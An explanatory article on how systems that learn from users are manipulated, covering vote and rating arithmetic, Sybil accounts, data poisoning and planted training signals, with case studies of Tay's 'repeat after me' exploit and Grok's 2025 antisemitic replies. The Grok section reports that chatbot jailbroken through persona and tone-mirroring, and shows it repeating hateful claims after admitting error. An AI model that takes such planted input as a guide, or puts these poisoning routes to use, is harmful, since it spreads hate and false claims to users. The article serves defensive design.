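# Manipulation of systems that learn directly from user input

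## How systems learn from their users, and the choices that expose them

Many online services learn from user input, which means they change what they show other people based on what their users do. The service may update a model, a count, a ranking or a stored record to do this. For example, a search engine ranks a page higher when more sites link to it, a map marks a road as slow when the phones travelling along it stop moving, and the maker of a chatbot trains the next version on answers that users rated highly.

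People who understand how a system learns from its users can manipulate it. Website owners raised chosen pages in Google's results by linking to them with agreed wording (Google bombing), and Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016. Both are examples of coordinated manipulation, in which several accounts are used together to move a system's output towards a chosen result.

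### The loop, and why operators run it

Services differ greatly in how they work, but they all run the same loop. Users click, type, link, vote or report. The system records some trace of the action, combines it with everyone else's, and changes its shared state, the part of the system that user input can change and that affects other users. Vote totals, lists of search suggestions and the weights of a language model (the numbers set by training) are all shared state. The system then shows the result, and people act on what they see. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop for recommendation services into three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's results back to users, whose next actions become new data.

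Operators accept the risk of manipulation because user data is very useful to them. It is cheaper than the usual alternative of paying people to label examples, which also draws on a limited pool of workers (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*). It is also more current. A query about this morning's earthquake gets clicks within minutes, before any expert has labeled results for it. And for some things no better measure exists. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that ranking systems use downloads or follower counts as a stand-in for a song's quality, which can't be measured directly. That works if good songs become popular early and then gain more listeners because more people see them.

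User data also comes close to real use, which paid labellers can only imitate. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 with conversations and ratings from its public website. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the new version's responses good, against 85.3% for the old one, though the training also used paid annotators' labels. An automatic classifier flagged about 30% of participants in the same data for adversarial conversations or toxic messages.

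Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers react to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give a similar reason for this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: engineers can simulate a computer well, but they are bad at simulating the person who uses it. In a comparison on live traffic, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor's volume of use is apparently high enough for them to justify a permanent training operation.

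### A list of ten songs

Suppose a small music site lists ten songs in order of yesterday's plays. A thousand people visit each day and each plays one song. Yesterday the top song had 190 plays and the bottom one had 40. To move the bottom song to the top, its fans need 151 extra plays before midnight. If the site counts every play, one fan with a script can supply them all. If it counts one play per account, the fans need 151 accounts. They can recruit friends or open Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts or devices that one party controls and presents as separate users.

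The next morning the song is first on the list, where a thousand ordinary visitors find it. The fans may now be able to stop promoting it, because people notice the top of a list more than the bottom. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) gives a common formula in which the chance that a user notices the item in place k is proportional to 1/k^β, where β sets how steeply attention falls. With β = 1, users are ten times as likely to notice the first item as the tenth. If visitors played whatever they noticed, the song would stay first without further help from the fans. But if they dislike it, it will sink as soon as a new day's count replaces the old one.

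In *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers ran an online market of songs by unknown bands for 12,207 participants and inverted the songs' true popularity on the display. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole. Because the researchers set the false ranking themselves, the experiment shows what can happen once a false ranking is displayed, but it did not measure how much work users would need to do to create one.

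### Five design choices

In building that list, the owner of the music site chose which signal to count, who could contribute and with what weight, how to combine the contributions, how fast the result would reach others, and what to check before and after. The owner probably didn't think of any of these five choices as a security decision.

The system learns from plays, and each play takes one click. The owner could instead count only songs played to the end, or only purchases. Either would take the fans more time or money and leave the owner with fewer data points. Chen and colleagues separate explicit feedback, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback, such as clicks, views and purchases. People produce implicit feedback while doing something else, so there is far more of it, but a click is a weaker sign of what somebody thought than a rating is.

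A rule of one vote per account is only as strong as the obstacle to opening a second account. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central server. He showed that without a central authority, Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. A website's owner is a central authority, so the result does not rule out a defence. The owner can make extra accounts harder to open, but the checks vary in strength. An email address costs nothing and a phone number costs a little, while a passport check would stop most fakes but also many honest listeners. The owner can also weight accounts unequally, for instance by giving more say to those with a long record of ordinary use, but fans can respond by buying or ageing accounts in advance.

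How the site combines contributions can matter as much as who sends them. If it used average star ratings instead of plays, twenty accounts that each gave five stars would raise a song with five ratings from an average of 3 stars to 4.6. The same twenty ratings would raise a song with 2,000 ratings and the same average only to 3.02. Averages are therefore easier to manipulate for obscure items than for well-known ones. The time window also matters. With a daily count, the fans need fewer fake plays to promote a song but have to repeat them every day, while an all-time total requires more fake plays but counts them permanently.

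Speed decides how long anybody has to notice. A list that changes at midnight gives the owner some hours to look at the day's plays. A list that changes every minute gives the fans instant feedback on what works. For trained models this choice has a vocabulary of its own:

- Online learning updates a model continuously from incoming data while it serves users.
- Batch retraining collects user data, then trains and tests a new version before it replaces the old one.
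- A model with frozen weights does not change between releases, whatever users say to it.

Online learning differs from batch retraining in whether updates are tested before release, and the interval between updates matters little. Cursor can ship a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, but it runs each candidate through its test suites first, so this is very fast batch retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, traces several real incidents to systems that updated continuously. Besides Tay, it lists Gmail's spam filter, to which attackers sent millions of emails in the hope of changing what it let through. In each incident, the attackers prepared their material after the system's release and counted on the system to learn from it in the next update.

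Before publishing the list, the owner of the music site could compare the day's plays with something the fans do not control, such as ticket sales, or hold back any song whose plays quadruple overnight until a person has looked at it. Afterwards, the owner can watch for complaints and keep the previous list ready for a rollback, the return of a live system to an earlier version after a bad update. But a check catches only what it measures. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs. A model that is wrong about one company or one politician and normal about everything else could easily pass a test of general quality, like the ones most developers run before a release.

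A strict choice in one part of a system can make up for a loose one elsewhere. For example, a chart that counts purchases can probably update every hour safely, but one that counts anonymous clicks needs either a delay or very good checks.

### Bias, private mischief and coordination

Honest feedback is also skewed, so a designer who treats every distortion as an attack will suspect honest users. Chen and colleagues name four distortions that enter when users produce the data. Selection bias arises because people choose what to rate. A survey they cite compared ratings of randomly assigned items with ratings of items users had picked, and found that users tend to rate items they like, as well as those they find especially good or bad. Exposure bias arises because users can't click on items the system never showed them. Conformity bias pulls ratings towards other people's opinions, and position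 bias favours items at the top of a list. The feedback loop then amplifies all four, because the system uses the skewed data to choose what people see next. Nobody intends this outcome, and in principle the operator can measure and correct the skew, for example by showing some items at random.

Correcting for bias in honest users' clicks can make manipulation easier. One common method divides each click by the chance that the user noticed the item. With β = 1 in the formula above, a click on the tenth song then counts ten times as much as a click on the first. This is sensible for honest visitors, since someone who scrolled to the bottom and clicked has shown real interest, but it also lets fans of the tenth song promote it with fewer clicks.

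Coordinated manipulation differs from bias in that a group picks the result first and supplies input to match, whatever its motive. Researchers also call this behaviour algorithmic collective action. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, define it as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model, and regard it as a useful complement to regulation. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions work on strategies to win more exposure for underrepresented artists on music streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, worked out how a group can estimate its own effect before it acts, and tried their methods on product evaluations. An operator may sympathise with the artists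 but not with a ring of fake reviewers, yet the data from both may look much the same, so a defence that stops the reviewers is likely to stop the artists too.

Data poisoning means supplying training data chosen to change a model's later behaviour. It overlaps with coordinated manipulation, but one person can do it alone. The fans of the tenth song did not poison any data, because the site does not train a model.

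Some users mislead a system only for themselves. A man who talks a chatbot into agreeing that the moon is hollow has changed one conversation. He may embarrass the company by posting a screenshot, but the next person to ask about the moon gets the ordinary answer. His conversation affects what the system tells other users only if the operator carries it over to them, for instance by training on it. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar distinction between attacks on language models. A direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user, while indirect prompt injection works through material that the attacker controls and that the model takes in while serving someone else.

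### Where the input lodges

User input can end up in three places: the weights of a model, a count or stored record outside the model, and the context, which is the text a language model reads when it answers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, rank a similar set of layers by permanence and the effort needed to change them. Weights take the most effort to change, because changing them requires training, but they retain information most reliably. External memory is easy to write to and easy for people to read, but the model has to look things up in it each time. Context is the quickest to fill and the first to be lost.

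The ranking also indicates how much effort it takes to manipulate a system by each route. A group trying to change a model's weights needs its data to survive collection, filtering, training and testing. To change the context, the group may need only one post, provided the system retrieves it when another user asks a question. This can happen in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant ones along with the question. Vassilev and colleagues note that this method lets an operator change the information available to a model without retraining it. Users who can write to the collection can also change that information.

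Freezing a model's weights does not stop the system around it from learning. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the major language-model platforms never update weights for individual users and instead rely on context-based memory to retain information. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave a frozen model an external memory in which to store verdicts and corrections from its own work. With Mistral Large, first-attempt success rose to 2.6 times that of a version that could only consult a fixed set of documents. If such a memory stores corrections from many users, a false correction from one can reach the others without any retraining.

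Each of the three places where a system can store what it learns may be private to one user or shared, so the place alone does not determine the danger. Dennis and colleagues propose nightly training that would store a person's preferences in a small add-on to the weights for that person's use, and a user who fed it nonsense would mostly hurt himself. Play counts can likewise be private, as in one listener's history, or shared, as in a site's public chart.

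The places also differ in how an operator can remove bad input. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can inspect and edit a memory kept outside the model. The owner of a chart can subtract suspect plays if the site kept a log of who played what. Removing bad input from weights is less direct. The operator can return to an earlier version, losing whatever the model has since learned from honest input, or retrain without the bad data once somebody has identified it. A single forum post can pass through all three places, first as a stored record, then as context when a chatbot fetches it for another user, and months later as training data for a new model. Deleting the post clears the record and stops chatbots from fetching it for later answers, but whatever the new model learned from it stays in the weights.

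## Tracing how one user's words reach everyone else: Tay and Grok

Before choosing any safeguard, a designer needs a list of every path by which one user's input can appear in what the system shows somebody else, because a safeguard on one path does nothing for the others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of a path that the designers missed. Most of the evidence points to a path that required no learning, although people usually say that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist.

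### Sixteen hours in March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company wanted to research "conversational understanding" and made the bot talk like its intended audience, Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations with no major incident reported.

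Tay answered people publicly on Twitter. It gained over 50,000 followers on its first day and sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and last messages, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. That is about 100 a minute, too many for anyone to read before they went out.

The best chronology of the abuse comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who read the threads about Tay on 4chan's /pol/ board, an anonymous forum whose members enjoy provoking people. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), he dates the first thread to 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, the board's users baited the bot more or less at random and got little beyond some laughs. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered the command "repeat after me", which made Tay send back whatever the user typed next. Five minutes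 later, somebody posted instructions on the board, with an example.

Tay signed off shortly after midnight. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and blocked users who had prompted them. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) quoted the company blaming a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability in Tay in a coordinated attack, but he did not name the vulnerability.

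Some users coordinated, though very loosely. Gizmodo found numerous 4chan threads about the merits of trolling the bot. After 16:55 coordination hardly mattered, because anyone who had read the instructions could make Tay publish a slur without help.

### Dictation

The Verge searched Tay's tweets the day after the launch and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat, though some of the odder remarks were unprompted (reprinted in Zeus News, 2016). In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security writer Davi Ottenheimer says that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was almost always dictation. He says few people noticed because users would dictate a sentence, wait for Tay to repeat it, and screenshot only Tay's reply, so the sentence looked like Tay's own.

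Ottenheimer's claim is stronger than the evidence he published. He posted a small sample, which he said was not random, and Microsoft's deletion of the tweets made his count difficult for others to repeat. Still, he and The Verge agree on the main point, and the instructions on 4chan show that users were sharing the trick.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows where the function came from. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas argued that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that runs on scripted patterns and responses. His own trial of ALICE doesn't quite support this, because the online version echoed text after "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Some kind of scripted rule is plausible, since an instruction to copy text is unlike ordinary chat. But the link to ALICE is a guess, and Thomas said he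 had no access to Tay's code.

Dictation works even on a system that learns nothing. Tay's public timeline was shared state, a stored record under Microsoft's name that any Twitter user could add a line to. Tay may not have used a dictated sentence again after tweeting it, but the tweet stayed up until Microsoft deleted it, and retweets and screenshots spread it much further. A designer who listed only the ways to change the model would have missed this path.

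### Offensive answers that nobody dictated

Tay generated some of its worst answers itself. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Thomas recovered the Gervais thread from Google's cache and confirmed that no "repeat after me" came before the answer. A reporter for MIT Technology Review only teased Tay about its abilities, and it replied with a remark about Taylor Swift and rape.

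A leading question supplies a premise, and a program that composes its reply to fit the message builds its reply on that premise. Tay's answers on feminism fit this description. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also said that it loved feminism. These contradictions are only weak evidence that leading questions, rather than learning from users, produced the answers. If users had taught Tay a view, its answers would probably mostly favor one side, but a bot that had learned from thousands of people who disagreed with each other would also contradict itself.

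Microsoft said only that it had built Tay from "relevant public data" that it had cleaned and filtered, and it did not publish the data. MIT Technology Review's reporter wrote that the training set consisted of nasty tweets, but gave no evidence. If the data did include tweets written before Tay existed, the words of the people who wrote them may also have reached Tay's audience without their knowledge.

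A user who asks leading questions has less control over the bot's exact words than one who dictates them, but can easily ask fifty questions and post a screenshot of the worst answer. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, so the collections that circulated in the press are weak evidence of what a typical reply looked like.

### Whether Tay learned from its conversations

The common story is true only if conversations with some users changed what Tay later said to others. Microsoft encouraged people to believe this. Before the trouble, it told them that Tay got smarter the more they chatted with it, and afterwards it told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Microsoft didn't specify in either statement what changed or how soon. It might have been updating the model during those 16 hours, adding users' phrases to a stock of possible replies, or collecting conversations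 for later. The last possibility best fits a spokeswoman's remark, which Ottenheimer quotes from a news report, that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products".

Later accounts, including the NIST taxonomy, have mostly assumed that Tay learned from users. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe Tay as learning from interactions with Twitter users, but they study how people attributed agency to the bot, not how its software worked. Quartz was more careful at the time and wrote that it was unclear how much Tay had "learned".

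Thomas first wrote that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations, with Tay reinforcing them as the trolls went on. He then looked for direct evidence of this, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. As far as he could see, Tay repeated dictated text only straight after the command. His search was partial, and Microsoft had already removed many tweets, so it doesn't rule out learning.

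Thomas quotes a developer who had good evidence that his or her own chatbot had learned lastingly from a single user. The bot "went casually racist" a day or two after it went live, and the developer traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user by reading the logs, which recorded who had said what and when. Months later, the bot still occasionally made racist remarks to other people. On the public evidence, lasting learning in Tay is possible but unproven. Microsoft presumably had similar logs, but it published neither the logs nor the code, and it didn't say whether the model or any store of phrases changed while Tay was live.

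On 30 March Microsoft briefly put Tay back online by accident during testing. Fortune (2016) describes the bot as stuck in a loop, talking to itself and several other accounts, and sending "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Its tweets mentioned its own username, so it was apparently also taking its own messages as input and answering them. Microsoft made the account private and in December released a successor, Zo.

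### Why filters and user studies missed it

Lee wrote that his team had built a lot of filtering into Tay and run user studies, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Tay's replies showed signs of this filtering. It gave stock answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, and rejected Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, in nearly identical words each time. But the filters covered only subjects that somebody at Microsoft had thought of, and the cleaning of the training data dealt with text that existed before the launch. Neither measure checked a sentence that a user supplied and Tay immediately repeated.

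A filter on outgoing tweets would have caught the crudest messages that users dictated to Tay. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested at the time that Tay should refuse to engage with words such as "Holocaust" or "genocide". Such a filter has to check the user's question as well as the answer. The reply "It was made up" contains no offensive word, and it is Holocaust denial only because of what the user had asked.

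User studies have a different weakness. Their participants are there to chat, and with no audience to impress, they have little reason to look for a hidden command. Even 4chan users needed nearly six hours after the first thread to find Tay's. At its average rate of 6,000 tweets an hour, Tay sent roughly 35,000 tweets in that time. If the chance of finding the command was about 1 in 35,000 per exchange, a study with 1,000 exchanges had about a 3% chance of finding it. This estimate is very rough, and participants in a friendly study would probably have been less likely to find the command than people trying to break the bot. On Twitter, one discovery was enough because the finder could tell everybody else.

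Lee's explanation implies that Microsoft needed more hostile testing. Thomas thought the fault lay in ordinary quality control, because if a developer had written "repeat after me" as a rule, someone should have noticed it and removed it. Thomas's remedy seems better for this fault. Hostile testers need luck to guess a rare command, but an engineer who lists everything that can put a user's words into a public tweet will find it. Answers the bot composes itself are harder to check because no single line of code produces them, so hostile testing is probably the only option for those.

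### Grok in July 2025

Nine years later, xAI's chatbot Grok failed on the same social network, by then called X, for about the same length of time. Any user can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, nearly 1.1 million tweets. People often asked Grok to settle political arguments, and several of them might post in the same thread. This matters for tracing how one user's words reach others, because the person who tags Grok often didn't write the posts above.

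On 8 July 2025 an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently a troll's invention, called children who had died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Users asked Grok about the post. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) documents replies in which Grok wrote that people with surnames like hers kept turning up in anti-white activism, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with them, and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Several users pointed out that Grok had misidentified the person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. According to CBS News, Grok admitted the error several times, then returned to the antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation.

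xAI published its explanation a few days later, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to code upstream of the bot had added a set of outdated instructions to what the model received with each request. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on X the following afternoon. The underlying language model, the company said, had not changed. Its engineers varied the instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies and found three culprits:

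- Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat what the post had already said.

A language model has to read the earlier posts in a thread to answer a question about them, but the second of these instructions told Grok to take its tone from them as well. According to xAI, this reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, including hate speech. Somebody who wrote three hateful posts could therefore affect a reply that a stranger requested, without changing any weights or speaking to Grok.

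Migliarini and colleagues found a related weakness across their collection, in which users got past Grok's safety training without elaborate technical tricks by having it adopt a persona or mirror their tone. The data cover seven months, so the weakness probably was not limited to the 16 hours.

### Doubts about xAI's account

There are good reasons to doubt that the faulty update explains everything, starting with the timing. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who said that Grok had used "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme, hundreds of times and that the behaviour was not new. He blamed instructions that xAI had added a few days before. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had announced a significantly improved Grok on 4 July, and over that weekend the company instructed the bot to treat media viewpoints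 as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an exchange from before the worst posts in which Grok was already blaming Jewish executives for subversive themes in Hollywood films.

Some observers also doubted that a few lines of instructions could have such a large effect. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who had worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was the more likely cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he compared relying on one line to hold back Nazi rhetoric to fixing an aeroplane's wings on with duct tape. Thezvi was confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He also quoted a user who had noticed a larger edit two days earlier, which removed warnings to be careful with X posts and web search results.

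Both men were writing or speaking before xAI published its full account, and they were judging the one line about political incorrectness that outsiders could see. Neither knew of the instruction to reflect a post's tone, which better explains why the replies followed the threads. Two other pieces of evidence support xAI's account. According to thezvi, all reports at the time said that Grok's private version had stayed normal, as one would expect if the fault lay in the public bot's instructions and the posts it was reading. In New York Times tests, which The Decoder summarises, simple edits to the instructions quickly shifted Grok's political answers, although its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. That is a much smaller change than praise for Hitler, so the tests show that instructions matter but not that they were sufficient here.

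Nobody outside xAI can check the claim that the model was unchanged. xAI publishes Grok's instructions, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* says the company documents little about its training data or methods, and calls the explanation a flimsy excuse. In its first statement, on 8 July, xAI had mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". In June, Musk had also asked people on X for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok. Czopek reports that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths. xAI has not said which of the replies, if any, it used.

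The most likely explanation is that the model was already easy to push in this direction, its instructions were loosened over the weekend, and an update then added an instruction to match the thread. We can't tell from screenshots how much each contributed. Thezvi points out that a post to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so the visible text may not show everything the bot was answering. The cropped pictures of Tay's dictated tweets also didn't show what the bot was answering.

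### The same words come back through search

xAI deleted the outdated instructions and tested the bot again, including on simulations of the threads that had set it off. It also replaced the model, moving from Grok 3 to Grok 4 on 9 July. The name "MechaHitler" came back all the same. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give and searched the internet, where it found a viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation and the repair. The company added an instruction that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about Grok's identity and preferences, and soon had to add the words "even when asked".

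The new model could find the name by searching posts and news stories about the old model, even if its weights did not contain it. Thousands of people had spread the joke, mostly without intending to manipulate anything, and search then brought it to the next users who asked. Rolling back the model would not have removed the name from those posts and stories.

Frozen weights would not have stopped users from dictating what Tay said, and according to xAI, they did not protect Grok. Any bot that reads other people's posts before it answers can be manipulated through those posts. The operator can limit this influence but can't eliminate it without making the bot useless for questions about the posts.

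Most of xAI's published repairs were themselves instructions, such as one to assume that X users' viewpoints are biased. Instructions are easy to add and take effect at once, but they enter the model's input alongside the posts they warn against, and the model may not follow them. A separate filter that blocks hateful replies before they go out, which Messing recommended and which xAI said on 8 July it had introduced, works even when the model ignores its instructions. But the filter has to recognise a bad reply, and it will usually miss a plausible false statement.

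### A path table for a simple chatbot

Suppose a town library runs a chatbot on its public forum. Anyone with an account can tag it in a thread to get a reply there. Before answering, it reads the thread and searches old forum posts. It also keeps a shared file of corrections from users, such as a new closing time for the reading room. Every three months, the library retrains it on conversations that users rated highly. The table lists the paths by which one user's words could reach other users, and the checks the library might put on each.

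| Path | Who can write to it | Who reads the result | How long it lasts | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies, including repeated text | Anyone who tags the bot | Everyone who opens the thread | Until staff delete the reply; screenshots last longer | No command to repeat text; a filter that reads question and reply together |
| The current thread | Anyone who posts in it | Whoever tags the bot there, and other readers | While the posts remain in the text the bot receives | Instructions not to copy the thread's tone; the same filter on replies |
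| Search over old posts | Anyone who has ever posted | Anyone whose question matches a post | Until staff delete the post and update the search index | Preference for the library's own pages; labels showing who wrote each post |
| The bot's own old replies | Anyone who got the bot to write them | Anyone whose question matches a reply | Until staff delete them and update the search index | Exclusion of the bot's replies from search |
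| Shared corrections file | Anyone who offers a correction | Every user who asks about the subject | Until staff remove the entry | Staff approval; a record of who added what |
| Training on rated conversations | Anyone who chats and rates | Every user of the next version | Until a later version trained without the data, or a rollback | Screening of the data; tests before release |
| Instructions and code | Staff only | Every user at once | Until the next change | Review by a second person; trials on hostile threads; rollback |

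The library needs the last row in the table, even though it is not a path for users, because a change there can give users more influence through all the other paths, as happened with Grok.

A prankster might want the whole town to believe that the library closes on Saturdays. If the bot repeats text on command, the prankster can get the claim into one thread, where a few dozen people will see it. Spreading it through training would take up to three months, and the data would have to pass screening. Adding it to the corrections file takes one message, and if nobody approves entries, the bot will give the wrong hours to everyone who asks until a member of staff notices. The library should therefore start requiring approval for corrections before it spends anything on screening training data.

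Staff can test the table by telling the bot a harmless made-up fact from one account, such as that the library's cat is called Bartholomew. From a second, unconnected account, they ask for the cat's name in a new thread a minute later, the next day, and again after the next retraining. If the bot gives the name, some path carried it between the accounts, and the time it first appears narrows down which one. To separate the paths that take effect immediately, staff repeat the test with the corrections file switched off, then with search switched off. If Microsoft had published the result of such a test on Tay, there would be no dispute about whether Tay learned from users.

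## Working out how many participants it takes to steer a system

One prankster can change the opening hours that the library chatbot gives users if nobody has to approve corrections. Most shared state takes more people to change, because the system combines input from many users before it shows a result. An operator who knows how the input is combined can usually estimate the number of people by hand before launch.

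### Twenty colluders against four rules

Suppose 100 honest customers have rated a café, with an average of 4 stars, and twenty colluders then give it 1 star each. If the site shows the mean, the café falls to (400 + 20) / 120 = 3.5 stars. More generally, if n honest ratings have a mean of m, the number of colluders who must give a rating of r to bring the mean to t is:

k = n(m − t) / (t − r)

Bringing the café's mean rating down to 3 stars takes 50 colluders, and bringing it down to 2 takes 200. No number of 1-star ratings can bring the mean down to exactly 1.

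The site could show the median instead, which is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. Suppose the honest ratings were 30 fives, 45 fours, 20 threes and 5 twos. The table shows the result under each rule as the group grows.

| Colluders giving 1 star | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 20 | 3.50 | 4 |
| 51 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 101 | 2.49 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1 |

Twenty colluders do not move the median, but the median isn't always safer than the mean. About fifty people can bring either one down to 3, and a group that just outnumbers the honest customers can put the median at 1 while the mean is still near 2.5. The median is also easy to shift when honest customers disagree. If a café has 51 five-star and 49 one-star ratings, three more one-star ratings lower its median from 5 to 1, but its mean only from 3.04 to 2.98.

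Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate without limit. The mean's breakdown point is practically zero. If 100 people report a ten-minute queue and one reports 100,000 minutes, the mean is 1,000 minutes, while the median is still ten. The median's breakdown point is one half, and no rule that treats all contributions alike can do better, because beyond that point the bad data are the majority. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the data at each end before averaging, falls in between, with a breakdown point equal to that share. With 20% dropped at each end, the twenty colluders would move the café's score from 4.08 to 3.78.

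A breakdown point of zero sounds worse than it is for ratings, because a star scale limits how far any one rating can move the result. The operator needs to know how many people it takes to cause a change that matters, such as a half-star drop that pushes a café off the first page. Where users can type in any number, limiting the accepted range is a simple and effective first defence.

If a map shows a road as closed after a fixed number of reports, say 50, then 50 people can make any road appear closed, whether the map has a thousand users or ten million. Forty-nine can't do it alone, but if honest drivers have already sent 45 mistaken reports, five more are enough. The operator could instead require reports from a fifth of the drivers who use the road that day. That is 2,000 people on a road with 10,000 drivers, but only four on a lane with twenty. Requiring both conditions protects the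 lane too, but the map would then never show a real closure there.

When a system counts only recent input, the number of people needed to steer it depends on when they act. Suppose a site displays the phrase that the largest number of people searched for in the past hour, and the leading phrase draws 600 people in the busiest hour and 60 at four in the morning. A group would need 601 people to beat it at the peak and 61 at night. If 720 people each search once at random times over 24 hours, they add only about 30 searches an hour, which is too few to lead even at night. The same group could take the lead in the busiest hour if everyone searched during that hour.

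### The group's share of the contested item

The twenty colluders had a lot of influence because they supplied one sixth of the café's ratings. Even if the site has a million members, the 999,880 who didn't rate the café had no effect on the result. When k colluders join n honest raters, the group's share of the ratings is s = k/(n + k), and the new mean is (1 − s) times the honest mean plus s times the group's rating. The fewer honest ratings an item has, the larger the group's share, as with the obscure song on the music site.

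Most large services have far more obscure items than popular ones. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reports that close to half of the tracks in a public set of a million Spotify playlists appear only once. Two people can outvote everyone else on such a track. A small group can also dominate a search query that thirty people type in a month, or a forum with 200 members where fifteen vote on a typical post. Manipulating the results for a rare query usually affects few people, but a person's name is also a rare query, and the results can matter a great deal to that person.

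To estimate how many people it would take to steer a system, an operator can start with the items where a false result would do the most harm, rather than with the average item. For each one, the operator counts the honest inputs that the system will combine with the group's, solves for k, the number of inputs the group needs, and divides k by the number that one person can send. If the answer is twelve people, the members of an ordinary group chat could do it. The number of inputs one person can send depends on what fake accounts cost.

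### Planting a signal in training data

Similar arithmetic applies to a trained model, although it has no tally to inspect. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a firm that uses its users' data to train a classifier, a model that assigns labels. A group making up a fraction α of the users alters its data by an agreed rule, while the rest behave as before.

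The group chooses a signal, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and a target label, such as "database administrator". Each member adds the signal and changes the label on his or her own data to the target. Success, S(α), is the chance that the trained model gives the target label to a randomly chosen person's data once somebody adds the signal to it. The main theorem, which Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) write out in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, puts a floor under that chance:

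S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the signal's uniqueness: at most a fraction ξ of ordinary data already looks like data with the signal. A smaller ξ means a rarer signal.
- Δ measures the competition. For inputs that carry the signal, it is the largest gap in ordinary data between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the target. It is zero if the target is already the likeliest label, and close to 1 if ordinary data almost always point to another.
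- ε measures how far the trained model is from the best possible classifier for its data. Formally, it is the smallest total variation distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the training data and some data for which the model would be optimal.

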